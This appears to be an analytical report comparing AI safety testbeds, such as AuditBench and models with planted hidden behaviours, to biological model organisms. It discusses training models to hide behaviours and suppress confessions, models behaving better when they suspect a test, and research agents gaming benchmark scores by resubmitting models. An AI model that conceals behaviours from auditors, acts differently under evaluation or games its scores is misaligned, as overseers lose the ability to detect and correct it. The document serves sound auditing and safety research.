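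Ancestry is less straightforward, because only some models share it. Developers often make many models by fine-tuning one base model, and they know exactly which came from which, whereas biologists have to reconstruct descent from evidence. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses family terms for these relationships, comparing altered models with their "ancestor", the model from which training started, and with "siblings". But models that different companies train from scratch have no common parent, and resemble one another because their designs, training methods and texts are similar. This resemblance is closer to what Levy and Currie call circumstantial evidence of uniformity than to shared ancestry, so researchers have to establish case by case which features the models share.

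Researchers can also study selection among AI models, at least in miniature. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) uses very small language models as laboratory organisms, and attributes this use of the term to Hubinger and Páez. Dalla Riva asks which differences in the world a model must keep track of to predict text well, and proves that a model's best achievable prediction error equals an unavoidable minimum plus a penalty for treating different situations as the same. The penalty is zero only if the model keeps apart every pair of situations that its training text distinguishes. In the experiments, the "situations" were languages, represented by translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

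Dalla Riva then assumes that models form lineages with heredity, variation and selection, and shows that competition between them favours a lower penalty. This result depends heavily on those assumptions, and it does not show whether commercial models evolve in this way.

So Ankeny and Leonelli were too pessimistic about development and partly right about ancestry. But neither point has much bearing on whether models trained to misbehave meet the strict definition of a model organism. They fail it because their makers study one behaviour and not the whole system, and a living organism studied that way would fail it too.

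### What justifies the step from the laboratory model?

An experiment can be worthwhile without meeting the definition, as Ankeny and Leonelli insist in the case of dogs and turtles, but researchers then need another reason to think its results will carry over. The most direct test so far of whether results carry over concerns interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings to find out what it has learned. Researchers often try these methods on models with a planted behaviour, because they know what there is to find. Some earlier results looked very encouraging, but Szablewski and colleagues suspected that the usual ways of planting a behaviour made it unrealistically easy to find.

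They trained models with about a billion parameters to show three harmless behaviours. One set of models accepted eight false claims about baking cakes, another favoured Italian dishes whenever food came up, and a third mentioned submarines in any military context. The base models were Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, whose training data and procedure are entirely public.

Six of the seven training methods add the behaviour to a finished model. They use example conversations, invented documents such as news articles that mention the behaviour indirectly, or pairs of answers from which the model learns to prefer one (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Each of these three techniques is used with and without an equal amount of unrelated material. The seventh method is meant to be more realistic. The researchers reran a DPO stage of OLMo's original training with the behaviour worked into the data, as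 if the model had picked it up during normal development.

Altogether they made 61 models. They also trained 96 "students", each of which learned a behaviour only by imitating the outputs of another model, its "teacher". Most of the teachers came from the 61, and the rest were ordinary models given instructions in the prompt. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, to avoid passing on traits through hidden signals in the teacher's outputs.

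A stronger behaviour is easier to detect, whatever training produced it, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each behaviour were about equally strong. Nearly all came within six percentage points of the version with the more realistic training. In the main OLMo models, the cake facts appeared in roughly 23–31% of relevant answers, Italian food in 9–15% and submarines in 75–81%. Across the reported models, the behaviour appeared on average in 0.14% of answers to unrelated prompts. The researchers left the document-trained submarine models out of the main comparison because an investigator could sometimes guess the behaviour from ordinary answers.

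The team then applied four interpretability methods. An activation oracle is a second language model, trained to answer questions in plain language about the first one's internal activity. Activation steering adds back in the difference between the altered model's activity and its ancestor's, which exaggerates whatever the training changed. The logit lens translates activity partway through the model into words, and the Jacobian lens is a variant that works better in the early layers. For the oracles and for steering, an AI investigator had to identify the planted behaviour without being told what it was.

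How easily the methods found a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. The averages for the activation oracles show how large the differences were:

| How the model acquired the behaviour | How often the investigator identified it |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, more realistic method only | 10.8% |
| Imitated a directly trained teacher, all teachers | 16.3% |
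| Imitated a teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitated a teacher trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| Imitated a teacher given DPO after its normal training | 6.0% |
| Imitated a teacher trained by the more realistic method | 4.8% |

The more realistic training method gave oracles and steering about their lowest or second-lowest scores for every behaviour and both base models, although the logit lens did well on the Italian-food model trained this way. The training methods otherwise had no stable ranking. A method that hid one behaviour well could leave another easy to detect, and changing the base model sometimes changed the order. Submarine models trained on synthetic data were also harder to read than those trained on existing data.

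In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo models, mixing in unrelated material substantially lowered the success rate in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. Earlier work had suggested that such mixing reliably makes a behaviour harder to find. Random variation in training does not seem to explain these differences, because shuffling the data order had little effect. However, the team tested this only on the cake models.

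In Levy and Currie's squid example, Hodgkin and Huxley had grounds for thinking that nerves work alike across many animals. Szablewski and colleagues looked for similar uniformity among AI models of similar size that showed the same behaviour about equally often, and did not find it. A success rate from one such model is therefore weak evidence about another, and weaker still about a commercial model many times larger. The result also makes the worst-case argument harder to defend. Ward counts AuditBench, a public set of models with hidden behaviours, among the worst cases, but a behaviour planted by the usual methods may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

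The study's models are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour such as deliberate deception, and a taste for Italian food may not be a good stand-in for such behaviour. The more realistic method altered only one stage of training. The study also measured only how well people can detect a behaviour, so it does not overturn the finding that sleeper agents survive safety training. Checking that finding would require a similar study, with the same behaviour planted in many different ways.

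Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the Lottery models and found that some training methods had damaged them, which complicates the idea that realistic models are simply harder to read. Two cake models showed the planted behaviour equally often, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens worked better on the less damaged models, and its success correlated with their general knowledge (0.76) and the quality of their conversation (0.61). A method can therefore fail because the behaviour is well hidden or because the model is damaged, and measuring the strength of the behaviour does not show which.

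Wang and colleagues propose checking that the behaviour appears when it should and not otherwise, that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its reasoning and internal activity still look natural. They also suggest a partial repair by taking a weighted average of the altered model's learned numbers and those of its base model. If *q* is the share given to the altered model, each number becomes (1 − *q*) times the base value plus *q* times the altered value. A lower *q* restores more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour.

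These checks compare a model with its base model inside the laboratory, so they cannot establish that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Some models state during a test that they suspect they are being tested. They may not act on that suspicion, but if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence of good behaviour in use, even when the model in both places is identical.

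## Do AI testbeds have a repertoire behind them?

Wang and colleagues could re-examine the Lottery models because their creators had published them. Biologists depend on similar access when they order a strain of worm, and Ankeny and Leonelli count the stock centres that supply such strains among the components of a repertoire. They have not applied their list of components to AI testbeds, the shared models and benchmarks on which many groups test methods, and nobody else seems to have published such a comparison. The verdicts below are therefore this report's own interpretation.

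### AuditBench

The best test case is AuditBench, a set of 56 language models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4.

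The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers had another model rewrite the confessions to remove the admission, then trained on the results. The milder version of this second stage only taught the model to imitate the rewritten answers, while the stronger version, called KTO, also taught it to avoid the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the stronger training cut confessions from about 51% to 2% in the document-trained models and from about 9% to 1% in the conversation-trained models.

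They built the set to compare auditing tools. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a second AI checked whether any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. One such tool, text completion, makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format. Another, prefilling, forces the first words of the model's answer, and a third, user sampling, makes the model write the user's next message. In the "assisted" versions, a helper model writes many varied prompts for the tool.

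| What the investigator had besides chat | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

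Unassisted text completion was a good tool, but the investigator never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on document-trained models with the milder second stage and 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger one. On the latter, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

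One possible reason is that the researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all of which had received the milder training. Ankeny and Leonelli argue that biologists who adopt a gene-mapping technique developed on a model organism also take on the assumptions behind using that organism as a model. Researchers who tune an auditing tool on one kind of planted behaviour may bring similar assumptions to the next model they use it on.

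### Specimens, stocks and tools

AI testbeds have fixed specimens, because a downloaded model is a list of numbers that does not mutate. Two laboratories can work on identical copies, which worm researchers cannot quite do. But the name "AuditBench" covers more than one set of models. Sheshadri and colleagues announced a second version built on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, while their paper describes one built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. Groups that report a score "on AuditBench" may have used models built on either Llama or Qwen.

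The specimens are also less standard than they look. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller Qwen models against two conditions, set in advance, before using them. A model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show that behaviour more often than ordinary Qwen, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven models met both conditions. Users therefore need to check the models they download, although this result does not show that the Llama models are faulty.

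Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for anyone to download, is a partial equivalent of a stock centre. Wang and colleagues published a new set of models there with planted biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to recommend low doses for Asian patients. Copies never run out and cost little to send, so the money troubles that closed fly stock centres are less of a threat. However, Hugging Face is a general host and does not check that each model behaves as described.

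Shared tools are one of the closest matches. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training one takes a lot of compute, so the collection saves small groups a lot of work. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone browse the features, much as worm researchers look up genes. The company Goodfire has released similar tools for Llama, which Sheshadri and colleagues used.

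### People, money and property

The norm of sharing is strong. Sheshadri and colleagues released their training data, code and investigator along with the models, and other groups soon used them. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model report what it has learned, tested it with AuditBench's standard procedure, and beat every earlier tool. *WaXup* (2026), from another group, trained a similar tool on 520 models that a different team had made. That tool improved the score by only 0.36 percentage points on document-trained models with the stronger second stage.

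Training and meetings in this field partly match those in model organism research. Everyone who wrote the AuditBench paper worked at Anthropic or belonged to its fellowship or to MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers. Such programmes pass on skills that papers leave out. But the field publishes largely through blogs and general machine learning conferences, and its researchers do not seem to meet and identify themselves by the model they study, such as Gemma, as worm researchers do by their organism.

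Steady funding is the weakest match. Meta supplied AuditBench's base model, Goodfire some of the tools, and Anthropic most of the staff. Any of these companies could change its plans, and none plays the role of the government agencies that supported the fly stocks. The match on property rules is mixed, since open-weight models can be downloaded freely but come with licences, and Meta's licence restricts some uses of Llama.

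Closed frontier models are more like the commercial mouse, because private owners hold the most valuable specimens and decide who may study them. But a laboratory that buys a mouse can dissect it and breed from it, while a customer of a closed model can only send it text and read the reply. The company may also withdraw a version of the model before anyone repeats an experiment on it.

An open testbed can depend on a closed model. The AuditBench conversations came from a version of Claude that Anthropic does not sell to the public. It was trained only to be helpful, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Other groups can reuse the conversations, but to add a new behaviour to the existing fourteen in the same way, they would need a substitute for that model.

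Companies can also make open copies of models they study in private. In 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to find the hidden objective of a model it had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three teams succeeded. Anthropic later rebuilt the model on Llama and published it with its training data so outsiders could test their own methods on it.

### Norms of evidence

Sharing models does not settle what researchers should count as evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reviewed research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They praised the field for releasing data and code, but thought its experiments too weak for the claims made from them. They compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

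The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs, and funding for the field collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues say that research on scheming also relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, and has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They object to language that implies beliefs and intentions. In one experiment, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge after researchers told them to, so they may just have been following instructions. In another, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to cheat, although the model might have played badly.

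One researcher who had worked on several of the criticised experiments accepted much of this, and agreed that anyone estimating how likely a model is to misbehave needs good controls. But he thought controls matter less when the aim is to refute a claim such as "this model always follows its rules", because one clear counterexample is enough. He rejected the objection to mentalistic language, arguing that if a model plays a character, it makes sense to describe what that character wants, and that users mostly deal with the default assistant character.

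He is right about counterexamples, but they don't show how often a failure will happen, which is what a company or regulator usually needs to know. The research still has some value despite the criticism. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which uses public information to look for scheming outside the laboratory, accepts many of the same limitations and still concludes that the experiments point to worrying behaviour.

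Models with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, show why agreed measures matter. Edward Turner and colleagues built a set of these models for *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Researchers in this area usually report how often a model's answers are misaligned and how many are coherent, because a damaged model may produce alarming nonsense. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models, associated with medicine, finance and sport, with eight answers to each of 168 prompts, and reported misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%.

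Such figures depend partly on how the answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and design, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Rates around 30% are well above that baseline, but a rate of 5% might reflect only unusual training data.

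Gupta and colleagues call the field "pre-paradigmatic" in Kuhn's sense. For Ankeny and Leonelli, it could still have a repertoire, since a community can share one without sharing a theory. A more practical problem is that the field has no agreed way to score a model, so laboratories can't compare results even when they have identical models.

### What chess did to AI

A field can have most of these components and still learn little from its testbed. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time for chess by calling the game "the drosophila of artificial intelligence". Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, took the comparison seriously and asked how choosing chess had affected the field.

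Much of the appeal of chess came from what players had already built. They had a standard notation, which meant records of old games could serve as data, as well as numerical ratings, a large technical literature and regular tournaments. Chess programmers could therefore measure their progress every year, unlike researchers working on translation or reasoning. They also shared code freely, and from 1980 there was a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat the world champion.

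In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways for a computer to play chess. It could search every line of play to a fixed depth, or examine only promising lines, as people do. Shannon preferred the second but described only the first in detail. The first method uses minimax, in which the computer lists possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the end of each line, and works backwards, assuming each player will choose their best option.

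Minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and it played better with each faster computer. After a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the alternative. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second, and IBM then dismantled the machine. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, complained that "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies" if geneticists had spent their time breeding them to race.

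Ensmenger argues that chess never had the kind of revival in research that the fly did. Interest in flies waned once mapping their chromosomes became routine, but it revived when geneticists brought wild flies into the laboratory and began to study populations. His verdict on chess now looks too harsh, because in 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and chess again helped researchers test a general method. The decades of narrow work before AlphaZero still support his main point, that tournaments rewarded strong play whether or not it taught anyone about intelligence.

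AuditBench could have a similar effect, because it also gives each method a score. One reader of the LessWrong post *AuditBench* took the results as some evidence against looking for new white-box methods, which examine or alter a model's internal activity, though the reader acknowledged that few of the possible methods had been explored. In the original tests, steering models towards honesty made the investigator worse, but giving up on the approach after that one set of results would have been a mistake. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), by another group, reports that a new version of the technique found about 83–91% of the behaviours in the document-trained Llama models, against 35–39% for the original version.

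### Failures that researchers can measure

AI agents can now do this kind of score-driven research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one chip.

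A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved, (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. Because the geometric mean multiplies the fractions together, a method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall, even if it improved the others.

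The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains held on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had proposed ideas for. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

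Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out failures that nobody has a benchmark for. They add that some failures may appear only after days of independent work, so half an hour of training and a fixed test would miss them. They did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues also warn that, in research that people find hard to judge, automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe system.

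The agents also favored approaches that were already popular. For flattery, 98% of their methods used one basic approach already prominent in the literature. This may be efficient when the approach works, but cheap automated research could entrench a field's habits much faster than chess tournaments did.

### How long a testbed lasts

The worm has been useful for half a century, but AI benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Once nearly all the best models pass a test, it can no longer be used to rank them. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks like theirs have to be chosen again for each model, because the tasks are easier for more capable models.

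The representational scope of a set of misbehaving models may shrink even if the models themselves stay the same. AuditBench's models will still have their planted behaviours in ten years, but they are built on Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024 and already lags far behind the models that people most want to audit. Biologists who use mice to study humans rarely face this problem, because humans change little as a species over the course of the research.

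The methods for making a testbed can outlast any one set of models. Sheshadri and colleagues published the procedure that produced their models, so another group could apply it to a newer base model. A repertoire for AI might form around such procedures, with the models replaced every year or two. Researchers on thale cress took two generations to build their repertoire around a single plant, and AI researchers are unlikely to have that long with any one model.

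### The case for several testbeds

AI safety may do better without one dominant repertoire. Biologists who chose the worm knew they wanted to understand animals, and could check their findings in other living species. Safety researchers are preparing partly for failures in models that do not exist yet. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their training methods best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of models. If the whole field had adopted only the models that were easiest to audit, it would have been far too confident in its tools.

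Chen and colleagues found something similar within a single project. Improvements their agents made on just one benchmark did not generalise, but methods that had to satisfy several different benchmarks carried over to new tests.

Variety makes findings harder to combine. Mouse researchers complain about this with different strains, and AI researchers have the same difficulty with different models and judges. AI researchers could reduce it without settling on one model by agreeing on how to score answers, checking each specimen before publishing it, and always reporting which version they used. The check that only seven of 13 models passed required a group willing to test the models before relying on them, but no central institution.
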